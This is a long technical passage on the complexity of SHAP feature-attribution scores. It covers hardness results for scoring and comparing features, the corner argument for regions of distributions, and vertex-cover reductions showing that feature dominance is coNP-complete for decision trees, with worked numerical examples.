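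The equivalence separates familiar models into two groups. Van den Broeck and colleagues list linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees among the models with polynomial-time scores. The proof for sums of trees uses the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so it does not apply to a forest that decides by majority vote. Logistic regression is in the intractable group because computing its expected output is #P-hard, even under the uniform distribution, if the output is the model's probability rather than a yes or no. Neural networks with sigmoid units include logistic regression as a special case, so their scores are #P-hard too.

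### Counting accepted entities

Under the uniform distribution, the expected output is the fraction of entities that the classifier accepts. The sum of the scores then becomes a counting formula, which Arenas and colleagues state as

number of accepted entities = 2^n · (M(e) − sum of the scores on e).

Their example classifier accepts a conference paper that follows the guidelines and either has a deep theoretical result or has both a new framework and nice applications. For a paper with everything except the theoretical result, the scores are 23/64 for the guidelines, 15/64 each for the framework and the applications, and −9/64 for the missing result, which sum to 11/16. The classifier accepts this paper, so the formula gives 16 · (1 − 11/16) = 5 accepted entities. Counting them directly also gives 5, since four have the theoretical result and one has the framework and the applications without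 it.

Scoring is therefore at least as hard as counting accepted entities, which is #P-hard for arbitrary circuits. The fast algorithm requires both determinism and decomposability. By De Morgan's laws, we can replace every AND gate with OR and NOT gates, which makes the circuit trivially decomposable, or every OR gate with AND and NOT gates, which makes it trivially deterministic. Scoring therefore remains #P-hard if we require only one of the two properties.

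A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, each an AND of features or negated features. We can treat it as a decomposable circuit, but it need not be deterministic, because several terms may be true at once. Finding an entity that satisfies the formula is easy, since any term without a contradiction gives one, but counting all such entities is #P-hard.

For DNF formulas, a fast randomised algorithm can at least estimate the count to within any chosen percentage. Arenas and colleagues prove that the scores do not share this property. Take a DNF formula F and a feature x that does not occur in it, and consider the classifier "F or x" on an entity with x = 1, under the uniform distribution. The score of x is 0 if F is true on every entity, because revealing x then changes nothing, and positive otherwise. An estimate within 50% of the true score is 0 exactly when the true score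 is 0, so computing one would decide whether F is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem. They extend the result to monotone DNF formulas (those without negations) that have at most two features in each term.

These results concern relative error; a small absolute error is much easier to achieve. We can draw a random order and a random entity, record how the output changes when x takes its value from e, and average the results over many trials. Because each trial gives −1, 0 or 1, the number of trials needed to estimate the score with an error of at most ε grows only like 1/ε². This is enough to separate a score of 0.3 from one of 0.1, but not two scores that differ by 2^(−n).

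### Features that depend on each other

All of the fast algorithms so far assume a product distribution. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that the problem can become intractable under a naive Bayes distribution, even for a classifier that just outputs the value of the common variable. This classifier's expected output is trivial to compute, but deciding whether the common variable's SHAP score exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard. They prove this by reduction from the number partitioning problem, which is to decide whether a list of numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums.

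Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing scores is #P-hard under empirical distributions, in which each row of a dataset is equally likely. This holds even for classifiers that copy one feature, although a single pass through the data gives the expected output of any classifier. Decision trees can copy a feature, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute exact scores for trees under the distribution of a dataset, unless every counting problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time. In 2020, Lundberg and co-workers published a polynomial-time algorithm for scoring trees under a distribution derived from the tree. Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example on which it fails, and their result on datasets implies that the algorithm cannot be made exact and still run in polynomial time.

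The equivalence between scores and expected outputs therefore requires the features to be independent. If Cifuentes and colleagues had allowed dependent features, computing a single score would already be intractable, so the hardness of a region query could not be attributed to the region.

### Comparing two features at a known distribution

If scores take polynomial time, so does a comparison, since we can compute both scores and subtract. The difference also has a formula of its own, which Arenas and colleagues use in their proofs. It is a weighted average, over all coalitions S that contain neither x nor y, of the worth of S with x added minus the worth of S with y added:

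score of x − score of y = Σ w_|S| · [φ(S ∪ {x}) − φ(S ∪ {y})],

where w_i = i!(n − i − 2)!/(n − 1)!.

Comparing z with x in the three-feature example involves only two coalitions, the empty one and {y}, each with weight 1/2. The empty coalition contributes (3/4 − 5/8)/2 = 1/16. The coalition {y} contributes nothing, because acceptance is certain once two features are known to be 0. The total of 1/16 matches the difference between the two scores, 1/4 − 3/16.

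When a classifier's scores are intractable to compute, comparing two of them is probably intractable too in some cases, even though a comparison doesn't always require knowing either score. Arenas and colleagues studied monotone DNF formulas with at most three features in each term, under the uniform distribution. They prove that if a polynomial-time randomised algorithm could decide whether x scores higher than y, with an error probability of at most 1/4 on every input, then NP would equal RP. RP is the class of problems with polynomial-time randomised algorithms that never give a false "yes" and that miss a true "yes" with probability at most 1/4. Most theorists believe that RP is strictly smaller than NP, in which case no such algorithm exists. This also rules out ordinary polynomial-time algorithms, which are a special case of randomised ones.

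The proof translates each graph G into a monotone formula θ(G). The features are the nodes of G, and the formula has a term "a and b" for every two nodes a and b that are not joined by an edge. An entity represents the set of nodes whose value is 1, and θ(G) is false exactly when those nodes form a clique, a set in which every two nodes are joined.

The clique score of G is half the probability that a random selection of its nodes is a clique. The selection includes k random nodes, where k is a random number from 0 to n, and a coin toss decides each of the others. This score equals the SHAP score of a new feature x in the classifier "not θ(G) and not x", on the entity where x is 0 and all the nodes are 1. For a graph of two nodes with no edge, the probability is 3/4, 1/2 or 0 when k is 0, 1 or 2 respectively. The average is 5/12, so the clique score is 5/24.

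Two clique scores can be compared within a single formula. For graphs G and H on the same nodes, take the classifier

(θ(H) and x) or (θ(G) and y)

on the entity where x and y are 0 and all the nodes are 1. Revealing x = 0 switches off the first half, and revealing y = 0 switches off the second. By the formula for differences, the score of y minus the score of x is exactly the clique score of G minus the clique score of H. The classifier is a monotone DNF formula with three features in each term, so a fast comparison of features would also be a fast comparison of clique scores.

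A fast comparison of clique scores would in turn make it possible to estimate them. Arenas and colleagues use a series of reference graphs with t isolated nodes, in which all the other nodes are joined to each other. The clique scores of these graphs are easy to compute and fall as t increases. Comparing G with each reference graph in turn places its clique score between two neighbouring values, and the midpoint of those values is within 90% of the true score. (The printed formula for the reference scores leaves out some one-node cliques. For two isolated nodes it gives 1/8 rather than 5/24. The correction moves neighbouring scores closer together, so the proof still works.)

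Even such a rough estimate would solve an NP-hard problem. It is known to be NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have a clique of m nodes from graphs in which no clique has more than m/3. The difference grows if we replace every node with n² copies that are all joined to one another, and join copies of different nodes whenever the originals were joined. A clique of m nodes in the original graph gives at least 2^(mn²) cliques in the enlarged graph. If no clique in the original has more than m/3 nodes, the enlarged graph has at most 2^n · 2^(mn²/3) cliques. The clique scores in the two cases then differ by an exponential factor, so an estimate within 90% would distinguish them.

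The graphs in this proof have extremely small clique scores, so the hard instances are those where two features have nearly equal scores. If two scores differ by a few hundredths, random sampling will order them correctly with high probability, even for a DNF formula. Arenas and colleagues leave open whether there is a natural class of classifiers for which comparing features is easy but computing their scores is not.

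### Why the corners are enough

From here on, we assume that a single score can be computed in polynomial time. We can then decide in polynomial time whether x scores at least as high as y at a known distribution, by computing both scores and comparing them. To decide whether this holds throughout a region of distributions, it is enough to check finitely many of them.

SHAP polynomials are multilinear, meaning they are linear in each probability when the others are fixed. Subtraction preserves this property, so the difference polynomial d, the score of x minus the score of y, is also multilinear.

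If we start at any point of the region and vary only the first probability, d is linear along that probability's interval, so it takes its lowest value at one of the two ends. Moving the first probability to that end cannot raise d. We can do the same with each remaining probability in turn, until all of them are at ends of their intervals. The point we reach is a corner, and d is no higher there than at the starting point. The minimum of d over the region therefore lies at a corner. Choosing the end where d is higher each time proves the same for the maximum.

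In region B from the previous section, p_x lies between 1/3 and 1/2, p_y is 1, and p_z lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The score of x minus the score of z is (p_x − p_z)/2. At p_x = 0.4 and p_z = 0.5, the difference is −0.05, so x does not dominate z. Lowering p_x to 1/3 reduces the difference to −1/12, and then raising p_z to 2/3 reduces it to −1/6. These two steps move the counterexample from the interior of the region to a corner.

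### Short proofs and an exponential algorithm

By the corner argument, if x does not dominate y, then y scores higher at some corner. We can name that corner by stating which end of its interval each feature takes. The ends are part of the input, so the counterexample's probabilities cannot be too long to write down, which had been the obstacle to placing dominance in coNP. Checking the counterexample means computing two scores at that corner, without writing out the SHAP polynomial, which can have exponentially many terms. Cifuentes and colleagues conclude that FEATURE-DOMINANCE is in coNP for every class of classifiers whose scores take polynomial time to compute, which includes decision trees as well as deterministic and decomposable circuits.

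The other region queries are in NP for the same classifiers. If x scores q or more somewhere in the region, it also does so at some corner, and that corner is a short proof. The same is true of scores of q or less. For REGION-AMBIGUITY, the proof is two corners, one where the score is positive and one where it is negative.

REGION-IRRELEVANCY needs one more step, because the score may be 0 only in the interior of the region. If the score is at least 0 at one corner and at most 0 at another, it must be 0 somewhere on the line between them, because that line stays inside the region and the score varies continuously along it. Conversely, if the score is 0 at any point, its maximum is at least 0 and its minimum is at most 0, and both occur at corners. Two such corners are therefore enough to prove a "yes", and there is no need to find the point where the score is 0.

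We can still find that point easily by walking from one corner to the other, changing one probability at a time. On at least one step the score reaches 0 or changes sign. The score is linear on that step, so solving a linear equation gives a point with rational coordinates where it is 0. For the selector classifier with p_s = 1/2 and the other two probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, the selector's score is −1/8 at p_t = 1/4, p_u = 3/4 and 1/8 at p_t = 3/4, p_u = 1/4. If we raise p_t first, we reach the corner where both are 3/4, and the score there is 0.

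Checking every corner also gives an algorithm for deciding dominance. If k features have uncertain probabilities and the others are known exactly, the region has 2^k corners. The algorithm computes both scores at each corner and returns "no" as soon as y scores higher. The running time is at most 2^k times a polynomial in the size of the input, so only the number of uncertain features causes exponential growth. If k grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's size, the algorithm takes polynomial time. Ten uncertain features give 1,024 corners, and thirty give more than a billion. For the eight features of the Californian housing data, Cifuentes and colleagues had 256 corners to check.

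### Polynomials written out in full

An algorithm that avoids checking all the corners would have to exploit some structure in the difference polynomial beyond linearity in each variable. Cifuentes and colleagues show that deciding whether a polynomial that is linear in each variable reaches a given value in a box is NP-complete when the input lists the polynomial term by term.

Their proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of three features or negated features. It turns each clause into a product that is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For example, "x or not y or z" becomes (1 − x)·y·(1 − z). The polynomial f is minus the sum of these products. At each corner of the box in which every variable ranges from 0 to 1, f equals minus the number of false clauses. Since the maximum lies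 at a corner, f reaches 0 in the box exactly when some entity makes all the clauses true.

The formula for the three-feature classifier is a small example of the translation, with two features in each clause. The clauses "not x or not y", "not x or not z" and "not y or not z" give f = −(xy + xz + yz), which is 0 when at most one variable is 1, −1 when two are, and −3 when all three are.

This result does not prove that region queries are hard for classifiers, because the input to those queries is a decision tree or a circuit, which defines the polynomial only implicitly. To transfer the proof, we would have to construct a small tree with f as its SHAP polynomial for every 3-SAT formula. But we cannot choose the terms of a SHAP polynomial freely. Each term of f involves at most three variables, whereas a single accepted entity adds a product with one factor for every feature to the worth of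 the empty coalition. Shapley's rule also fixes the weights of all the terms. The 3-SAT proof therefore doesn't rule out that the polynomials that come from decision trees are an easy special case. Cifuentes and colleagues rule this out with a separate construction, based on the vertex cover problem for graphs.

### Absolute values

Checking the corners is not enough for absolute scores, as we saw with the selector classifier, because the absolute value of a linear function can be lowest in the middle of an interval. For example, |p − 1/2| is 1/2 at p = 0 and p = 1, but 0 at p = 1/2.

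Let f and g be the SHAP polynomials of x and y. The absolute score of x is smaller than that of y exactly where f − g and f + g have opposite signs. Both f − g and f + g are linear in each probability, so each has its extreme values at corners of the region. However, these may be different corners, and a counterexample needs opposite signs at the same point. The argument for signed dominance therefore does not provide a short counterexample here, so it does not show that the absolute version is in coNP.

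### The sense in which dominance is harder

The intervals of a region may have equal ends, and if all of them do, the region is a single distribution. Solving FEATURE-DOMINANCE then means deciding whether x scores at least as high as y at that distribution. The ordinary comparison is therefore a special case of the region query, so the region query is at least as hard in the worst case. Similarly, solving REGION-MAX-SHAP on a one-point region means deciding whether a single score is at least q, and repeated queries with different thresholds would locate the score.

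How much a region adds depends on the classifier.

| Classifier | One score | Comparison at a known distribution | Dominance over a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, deterministic and decomposable circuits | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Monotone DNF formulas with up to three features per term | #P-hard | no fast randomised algorithm unless NP = RP | at least as hard as the comparison |

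For decision trees, comparing two features' scores is in P when the distribution is fixed, but deciding whether the comparison holds over a whole region of distributions is coNP-complete. Dominance is therefore harder than scoring for decision trees, assuming P ≠ NP. For monotone DNF formulas, the comparison is intractable even when the distribution is known exactly. If dominance fails for these formulas, a corner of the region is still a short counterexample, but checking it requires comparing two scores that no known algorithm computes quickly.

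Dominance is harder than scoring only when both problems concern the same kind of classifier. Deciding dominance for a decision tree is no harder than computing the scores of an arbitrary circuit under the uniform distribution. We can use those scores to compute how many entities the circuit accepts, and an algorithm that can count accepted entities can answer every question in coNP.

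## Proving hardness with the vertex cover problem

Cifuentes and colleagues prove that the region queries are hard for decision trees by a reduction from vertex cover. They turn a graph into a small decision tree and a region whose corners correspond to sets of nodes, so finding a high-scoring corner amounts to finding a suitable set of nodes. A simple version of this construction proves hardness for REGION-MAX-SHAP, and a longer version proves it for REGION-AMBIGUITY. The hardness of feature dominance then follows with little extra work.

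### The vertex cover problem

A vertex cover of a graph is a set of nodes that contains at least one end of every edge. If the edges are streets and the nodes are junctions, a cover is a set of junctions from which guards can watch every street. Large covers are easy to find. The set of all nodes is a cover, and it remains a cover if any single node is removed, because each edge still has its other end in the set. The vertex cover problem is to decide, for a graph with n nodes and a number k, whether some cover has at most k nodes.

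For example, when k = 1, the answer is "yes" for the path with edges ab and bc, because {b} covers both edges. Adding the edge ac turns the path into a triangle and changes the answer to "no", because any single node misses the edge between the other two.

Vertex cover is in NP because a cover with at most k nodes is a short proof that the answer is "yes". Karp's *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems* (1972) showed that many classic problems, including covering problems, either all have polynomial-time algorithms or all lack them. Johnson's *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* (2012) describes Karp's paper as the first to show how widely NP-completeness applies, a year after Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently introduced the concept. Garey, Johnson and Stockmeyer later proved that vertex cover stays NP-complete for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing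 edges, and for graphs in which every node has only a few edges.

### Corners as sets of nodes

The reduction gives each node v of the graph its own feature, whose probability p_v can be anything from 0 to 1. The probabilities of all other features are known exactly. At a corner of the region, each p_v is 0 or 1. Each of the 2^n corners corresponds to a different set C of nodes, with p_v = 0 if v is in C and p_v = 1 otherwise.

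The entity e has the value 0 for every feature. Besides the nodes, there are two other features, x0 and w. Feature x0 has probability 1, and the query is about its score. Feature w has a small probability ε.

To find the score of x0 at a corner, we reveal the features in random order and average the change in the expected output when x0 switches from 1 to 0. Like x0, each node outside C is 1 until we reveal it and 0 afterward. Nodes in C are 0 from the start, and w is 1 with probability ε until we reveal it. The change therefore depends only on which features come before x0 in the order.

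### The construction for REGION-MAX-SHAP

The classifier accepts an entity in two cases and rejects it in all others:

- **Edge rule:** x0 is 1, w is 0, and exactly two nodes are 1, with an edge between them.
- **Size rule:** x0 and w are both 1, and all nodes are 0.

Both rules require x0 to be 1, so the classifier is certain to reject once we reveal that x0 is 0. The score of x0 is therefore minus the probability that the classifier accepts just before we reveal x0. It is never positive, and it is highest at the corner where acceptance is least likely.

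For the size rule to apply, every node outside C must come before x0, since otherwise it would still be 1. In addition, w must come after x0 and have the value 1. If C has ℓ nodes, then n − ℓ nodes lie outside it. Among these nodes, x0 and w, the last two places must go to x0 and then w, which happens with probability 1/((n − ℓ + 1)(n − ℓ + 2)). The size rule thus lowers the score by

ε/((n − ℓ + 1)(n − ℓ + 2)).

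This deduction grows with ℓ, because a larger set leaves fewer nodes that have to come before x0.

The edge rule penalises sets that are not covers. If C is a cover, the rule never applies, because any two nodes that are still 1 lie outside C, so no edge joins them. If C misses an edge uv, the rule applies whenever u and v are the only features after x0. This means x0 is third from last among the n + 2 features, followed by u and v in either order, which has probability 2/(n(n + 1)(n + 2)). The penalty is at least this large for every ε.

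It remains to choose ε and the threshold q. We want a cover with exactly k nodes to score q, and we want every missed edge to push the score below q. Both hold if the size deduction for k nodes equals the smallest possible penalty:

q = −2/(n(n + 1)(n + 2)) and ε = 2(n − k + 1)(n − k + 2)/(n(n + 1)(n + 2)).

A cover then scores at least q exactly when it has at most k nodes. A set that misses an edge scores less than q, because the penalty alone brings the score down to q or lower and the size deduction lowers it further. So x0 reaches q at some corner exactly when the graph has a cover with at most k nodes. By the corner argument, the same is true of the whole region.

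Cifuentes and colleagues write the deductions as sums of Shapley weights, which simplify to the fractions above. (In their appendix, the minus sign before the edge penalties disappears partway through the derivation, but the argument that follows it needs the negative sign and is correct with it.)

For three nodes and k = 1, the formulas give ε = 2/5 and q = −1/30. On the path, {b} scores exactly −1/30, so the answer to REGION-MAX-SHAP is "yes". On the triangle, the best corners are the two-node covers, which score −1/15. This is below q, so the answer is "no".

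This classifier has a small decision tree because it accepts only m + 1 entities, where m is the number of edges in the graph. The tree can test the features in a fixed order and reject as soon as the values tested so far match no accepted entity. Each inner node then lies on the path to an accepted entity, so the tree has at most (m + 1)(n + 2) inner nodes. REGION-MAX-SHAP is therefore NP-hard even for decision trees, and swapping the outputs 0 and 1 gives the same result for REGION-MIN-SHAP.

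### Building the threshold into the tree

REGION-AMBIGUITY has no threshold q in its input. It concerns the sign of the score, and in the construction above the score of x0 is never positive. The classifier must therefore add a fixed positive amount that raises the score above 0 for covers with at most k nodes and leaves it at 0 or below for everything else. Cifuentes and colleagues do this with a third acceptance rule and two sets of padding features, Y and Z.

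We can assume that k is less than n and that the graph has at least one edge, because the answer is otherwise "yes" without any search. Y and Z each contain n − k − 1 features, and together with x0, w and the nodes this makes 3n − 2k. The entity e is again all zeros. The probabilities of x0 and of all padding features are 1, that of w is ε, and those of the nodes range from 0 to 1. The classifier accepts in three cases:

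- **Bonus rule:** x0 is 0, w is 1, all of Y is 1 and all of Z is 0. The nodes can have any values.
- **Edge rule:** x0 is 1, w is 0, all of Y and Z is 1, and exactly two nodes are 1, with an edge between them.
- **Size rule:** x0 and w are 1, all of Z is 1 and all nodes are 0. The features in Y can have any values.

Only the edge rule and the size rule can apply just before we reveal x0, and only the bonus rule can apply just after. The score of x0 is therefore the probability that the bonus rule applies minus the probabilities that the other two apply.

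These probabilities all come from one formula. In a random order, the chance that one set of a features all come before x0 and another set of b features all come after it is a!b!/(a + b + 1)!. This equals B(a + 1, b + 1), where B is the beta function, given by B(s, t) = (s − 1)!(t − 1)!/(s + t − 1)! for positive whole numbers s and t.

The bonus rule applies only if the n − k − 1 features of Z come before x0, because they must be 0 by then. The other n − k features, w and all of Y, must come after x0, and w must be 1. The rule applies with probability ε·B(n − k, n − k + 1) at every corner, whatever C is.

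The size rule needs the n − ℓ nodes outside C before x0. It needs w and all of Z after x0, which is again n − k features, with w equal to 1. A cover incurs no edge penalty, so a cover with ℓ nodes gives x0 the score

ε[B(n − k, n − k + 1) − B(n − ℓ + 1, n − k + 1)].

Both terms require n − k features after x0. They differ only in how many features must come before x0, which is n − k − 1 for the bonus and n − ℓ for the deduction. Requiring more features before x0 makes the ordering less likely, so the bonus is larger than the deduction if ℓ is at most k, equal to it if ℓ is k + 1, and smaller for any larger cover.

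A set that misses an edge might still collect more from the bonus than it loses, so ε has to be small enough to prevent this. Suppose C misses the edge uv. The edge rule applies at least when the other n − 2 nodes come before x0, everything else comes after it, and w is 0. This has probability (1 − ε)·B(n − 1, 2n − 2k + 2). The penalty stays substantial as ε shrinks, whereas the bonus shrinks in proportion to ε. It is enough to choose ε so that

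ε·B(n − k, n − k + 1) < (1 − ε)·B(n − 1, 2n − 2k + 2).

The factorials in this condition have polynomially many digits in n, so a suitable ε is short enough to write down. Every set that misses an edge then has a negative score.

If the graph has a cover with at most k nodes, the score of x0 is positive at that cover's corner. If it has none, the score is 0 or negative at every corner and hence at every point of the region. If the graph has an edge, the score is also negative somewhere, because the empty set misses that edge. Thus x0 is ambiguous exactly when the graph has a cover with at most k nodes, and REGION-AMBIGUITY is NP-hard. Deciding dominance is hard too, because a feature that the tree ignores has a constant score of 0 and so dominates x0 exactly when there is no such cover.

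### Why the larger tree is still small

The bonus rule accepts 2^n entities, because it leaves all n nodes free. A decision tree doesn't need a separate path for each of these entities, because it doesn't have to test features that make no difference. With separate paths, the tree would be exponentially large, and the reduction would no longer take polynomial time.

The tree can test x0 first. If x0 is 0, only the bonus rule matters, so the tree tests w, Y and Z one after another and rejects at the first wrong value, without testing the nodes. If x0 is 1, it tests w. If w is 1, only the size rule matters, and the tree tests Z and the nodes but not Y. If w is 0, it checks that Y and Z are all 1 and then searches for one of the m accepted pairs of nodes, which takes at most mn further tests. With r features in each padding set, the tree has at most mn + n + 5r + 3 inner nodes. For the path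 with k = 1, 15 inner nodes are enough, while the full table has 128 rows.

### The path and the triangle worked out

Cifuentes and colleagues prove the general case without a numerical example. The scores in this example come from applying the formulas directly.

With n = 3 and k = 1, each padding set has a single feature, y or z, and there are seven features in all. The condition on ε becomes ε/12 < (1 − ε)/42, which holds for every ε below 2/9, so we can take ε = 1/10.

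For covers, only the bonus and the size deduction count. The bonus is 1/10 of B(2, 3) = 1/12.

- On the path, {b} is a cover with one node. The deduction is 1/10 of B(3, 3) = 1/30, so the score is (1/12 − 1/30)/10 = 1/200, or 0.005.
- Any two nodes form a cover of either graph. The deduction is 1/10 of B(2, 3), the same as the bonus, so the score is 0.
- All three nodes together give a deduction of 1/10 of B(1, 3) = 1/3, and the score is (1/12 − 1/3)/10 = −1/40, or −0.025.

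The set {a} misses the edge bc of the path. Its bonus and size deduction are the same as for {b}, which gives 0.005 before the penalty. The edge rule applies if b, c, y and z all come after x0 and w is 0. With probability 1/30, w comes first among these six features and x0 second, which makes w 0. With probability 1/6 · 9/10 = 3/20, x0 comes first and w happens to be 0. The penalty is 1/30 + 3/20 = 11/60, so the score is 1/200 − 11/60, about −0.178. By symmetry, {c} has the same score.

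On the path, the empty set misses both edges, ab and bc. The penalty for ab applies only when c comes before x0 and a, b, y and z come after it. Over both positions of w, this adds 1/105 + 9/10 · 1/42 = 13/420 to the penalty, and bc adds the same amount. The bonus minus the size deduction is (1/12 − 1/60)/10 = 1/150, so the score on the path is 1/150 − 13/210, about −0.055. On the triangle, the third edge adds another 13/420 to the penalty, and the score falls to about −0.086.

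| Set C | Score of x0, path | Score of x0, triangle |
|---|---|---|
| no nodes | −0.055 | −0.086 |
| {b} | +0.005 | −0.178 |
| {a} or {c} | −0.178 | −0.178 |
| any two nodes | 0 | 0 |
| all three nodes | −0.025 | −0.025 |

We can recheck the crucial entry, {b} on the path, using the weighted sum that defines the SHAP score. The bonus applies to coalitions that contain z but neither y nor w, with any selection of nodes. Their weights add up to 1/42 + 3/105 + 3/140 + 1/105 = 1/12. The deduction applies to coalitions that contain a and c but neither z nor w, with b and y optional. Their weights add up to 1/105 + 2/140 + 1/105 = 1/30. A tenth of the difference is 0.005, as before.

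On the path, the scores of x0 range from −0.178 to 0.005, so x0 is ambiguous. On the triangle, its highest score is 0, so it is not ambiguous. The two classifiers disagree on only one of the 128 entities, the one where every feature except b and w is 1. The triangle's classifier accepts this entity because of the edge ac.

### REGION-IRRELEVANCY

The same trees do not work for REGION-IRRELEVANCY, the query whether the score is 0 anywhere in the region. On the triangle, any two nodes give x0 a score of 0, so the answer would be "yes" even though no single node covers the graph. Cifuentes and colleagues therefore use one more feature in each padding set, n − k instead of n − k − 1. The score for a cover with ℓ nodes becomes

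ε[B(n − k + 1, n − k + 2) − B(n − ℓ + 1, n − k + 2)],

which is 0 when ℓ = k and negative when ℓ is larger.

If a cover has fewer than k nodes, we can add any other nodes until it has exactly k, and it is still a cover. So whenever the graph has a cover with at most k nodes, some corner has score 0. If the graph has no such cover and ε is again small enough, the score is negative at every corner and cannot be 0 anywhere in between. With ε = 1/10, the set {b} on the path now scores 0, and the highest score on the triangle is −1/300.

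### How artificial the hard instances are

The reductions prove that no polynomial-time algorithm answers these queries correctly for every tree, entity and region, unless P = NP. One family of hard trees is enough to prove this, and the trees used here are constructed to encode graphs rather than produced by training. The regions are also unusual, because they leave the nodes' probabilities completely unknown but fix the probabilities of the other features exactly. The feature x0 is always 1 in the population but 0 in the entity, so the query is about explaining an input that never occurs.

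The proof does not need x0 to have probability 1. This probability multiplies x0's whole score, so lowering it to 1/2 halves every score and changes no sign. For REGION-MAX-SHAP, the nodes' intervals also don't need to reach 0 and 1. In the three-node example, the highest score is −1/30 on the path and −1/15 on the triangle. Moving one node's probability by δ changes the score by at most δ, so we can let the intervals run from 0.005 to 0.995 and set the threshold to −1/20 without changing the answers. In general, the gap between "yes" and "no" scores shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/n, so a small trim is always possible.

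However, the intervals are still very wide. An analyst who estimates each probability from a few thousand observations has intervals a few hundredths wide, and the proof does not cover regions that narrow. It also does not cover regions where only a handful of features are uncertain and checking every corner is feasible.

Another doubt is that the scores in the padded construction become tiny as the graph grows. For n = 30 and k = 15, an ε that meets the condition keeps every positive score below 10^(−18). Nobody needs to know whether a score that small is above 0, so an analyst might hope that the problem becomes easy once we ignore such differences.

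This hope fails because the padding is not essential. We can add one feature t, with a known probability α, to the simple construction for REGION-MAX-SHAP. When x0 is 1, the classifier follows the edge rule and the size rule as before and ignores t. When x0 is 0, it accepts exactly if t is 1. In a random order, t comes after x0 half the time, so the new rule adds α/2 to the score of x0 at every point of the region. For three nodes with ε = 2/5, setting α = 1/10 gives x0 a highest score of +1/60 on the path and −1/60 on the triangle. For n = 30 and k = 15, a suitable α keeps all the scores at corners at least four millionths away from 0, and the margin again shrinks only like a power of n. It is therefore hard to find the right corner among exponentially many, even when the score there is large enough to measure.

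How hard an instance is also depends on the graph. Harris and Narayanaswamy (2022), in *A faster algorithm for Vertex Cover parameterized by solution size*, give an algorithm that takes about 1.25284^k steps, up to a factor polynomial in the size of the graph. The previous record, 1.2738^k, had stood for more than a decade. For k = 100, the new exponential factor is about six billion, while 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30. Given a tree built by the reduction, we can read the graph off its accepting paths and run this algorithm, so even these trees are manageable when k is small. But the reduction only translates graphs into trees, so a fast algorithm for vertex cover gives us no method for a tree that does not come from a graph.

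Proofs of this kind commonly use trees built for the purpose. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that computing one variant of the SHAP score is NP-hard for ensembles of decision trees, by reduction from 3-SAT. For a formula with m clauses, the ensemble has one tree per clause and m − 1 further trees that output 0 for every input. Training would be unlikely to produce these constant trees, but an ensemble may contain them, so a claim about all ensembles has to cover them.

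In a 2025 talk, Cifuentes and colleagues called their region queries intractable, but "only" NP-complete. The qualification is reasonable because general-purpose solvers for satisfiability and integer programming can solve many large instances of NP-complete problems. Theory does not fully explain why. In a 2010 introduction to a reprint of his 1972 paper, Karp wrote that the surprising success of many heuristics "remains a mystery". Experiments are needed to determine whether the problem is hard in practice for trained trees with dozens of uncertain features, since a reduction from vertex cover does not establish this.

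## Dummy features and the transfer of hardness between explanation queries

Dominance compares the scores of two features. If one of them always scores 0, the comparison depends only on the sign of the other's score, which is what ambiguity is about. Cifuentes and colleagues use this to carry the hardness of REGION-AMBIGUITY over to FEATURE-DOMINANCE, by adding a feature that the decision tree doesn't use and that therefore always scores 0. The equivalence they state fails for some inputs, but it holds for the vertex-cover trees, so their conclusion is correct.

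### Adding a feature that the tree ignores

We start with a decision tree, an entity e, a feature x and a region, and want to know whether x is ambiguous. The translation has four steps:

1. Add a new feature g to the n existing ones without changing the tree. The tree never tests g, so g is a dummy.
2. Give g the value 0 in the entity.
3. Give p_g any interval, such as the single value 0, and leave the other intervals as they are.
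4. Ask whether g dominates x.

(Cifuentes and colleagues call the new feature w, but the vertex-cover trees already have a feature of that name.)

Revealing g never changes the expected output, so every term in the sum for g is 0, and its score is 0 at every point of the region.

The score of x also stays the same. This needs a proof, because Shapley's weights depend on the number of features, which has risen from n to n + 1. Let c(i, n) be the weight of a coalition of size i when there are n features. Each old coalition without x now appears twice, once without g and once with it. Revealing x changes the expected output by the same amount in both cases, so we can add the two weights:

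c(i, n + 1) + c(i + 1, n + 1) = i!(n − i − 1)! · [(n − i) + (i + 1)]/(n + 1)! = i!(n − i − 1)!/n! = c(i, n).

For example, the weights for three features are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, and those for four are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4. The identity holds for each size, since 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 and 1/12 + 1/4 = 1/3. We can also get this result without algebra, because if we shuffle n + 1 features and then cross out g, every order of the remaining n features is equally likely.

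So g dominates x exactly when the score of x is never positive, and x dominates g exactly when the score of x is never negative. This gives four possible cases.

| Score of x in the region | Is x ambiguous? | Does g dominate x? | Does x dominate g? |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive at one point, negative at another | yes | no | no |
| never positive, sometimes negative | no | yes | no |
| never negative, sometimes positive | no | no | yes |
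| always 0 | no | yes | yes |

### A gap in the translation

The translation is a reduction only if x is ambiguous exactly when g fails to dominate it. The third row of the table violates this condition. In region B, for instance, the score of z in the three-feature classifier lies between 5/36 and 8/27, so it is always positive. This means z is not ambiguous, yet g does not dominate z.

Cifuentes and colleagues deal with this in the last sentence of their proof, where they point out that REGION-AMBIGUITY stays hard even when restricted to instances where the score of x is never positive when the answer is "no". The vertex-cover trees have this property, as the previous section showed, so the third row never occurs.

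A simpler argument avoids ambiguity. Given a graph and a number k, we build the tree, add g, and ask whether g dominates x0. The answer is "yes" exactly when the graph has no vertex cover with at most k nodes. This is the complement of the vertex cover problem, so it is coNP-complete. FEATURE-DOMINANCE is therefore coNP-hard for decision trees, and since it is also in coNP, it is coNP-complete.

For k = 1, the path and the triangle from the previous section now give trees over eight features. On the path, x0 scores 0.005 at the corner for {b}, so g does not dominate it. On the triangle, the highest score of x0 is 0, so g dominates it. This holds only because dominance allows ties. Strict dominance, in which g must score higher than x0 at every point, is also coNP-hard, but the proof needs the trees for REGION-IRRELEVANCY. In those trees, x0 scores 0 at some corner if a small enough cover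 exists and is negative everywhere otherwise.

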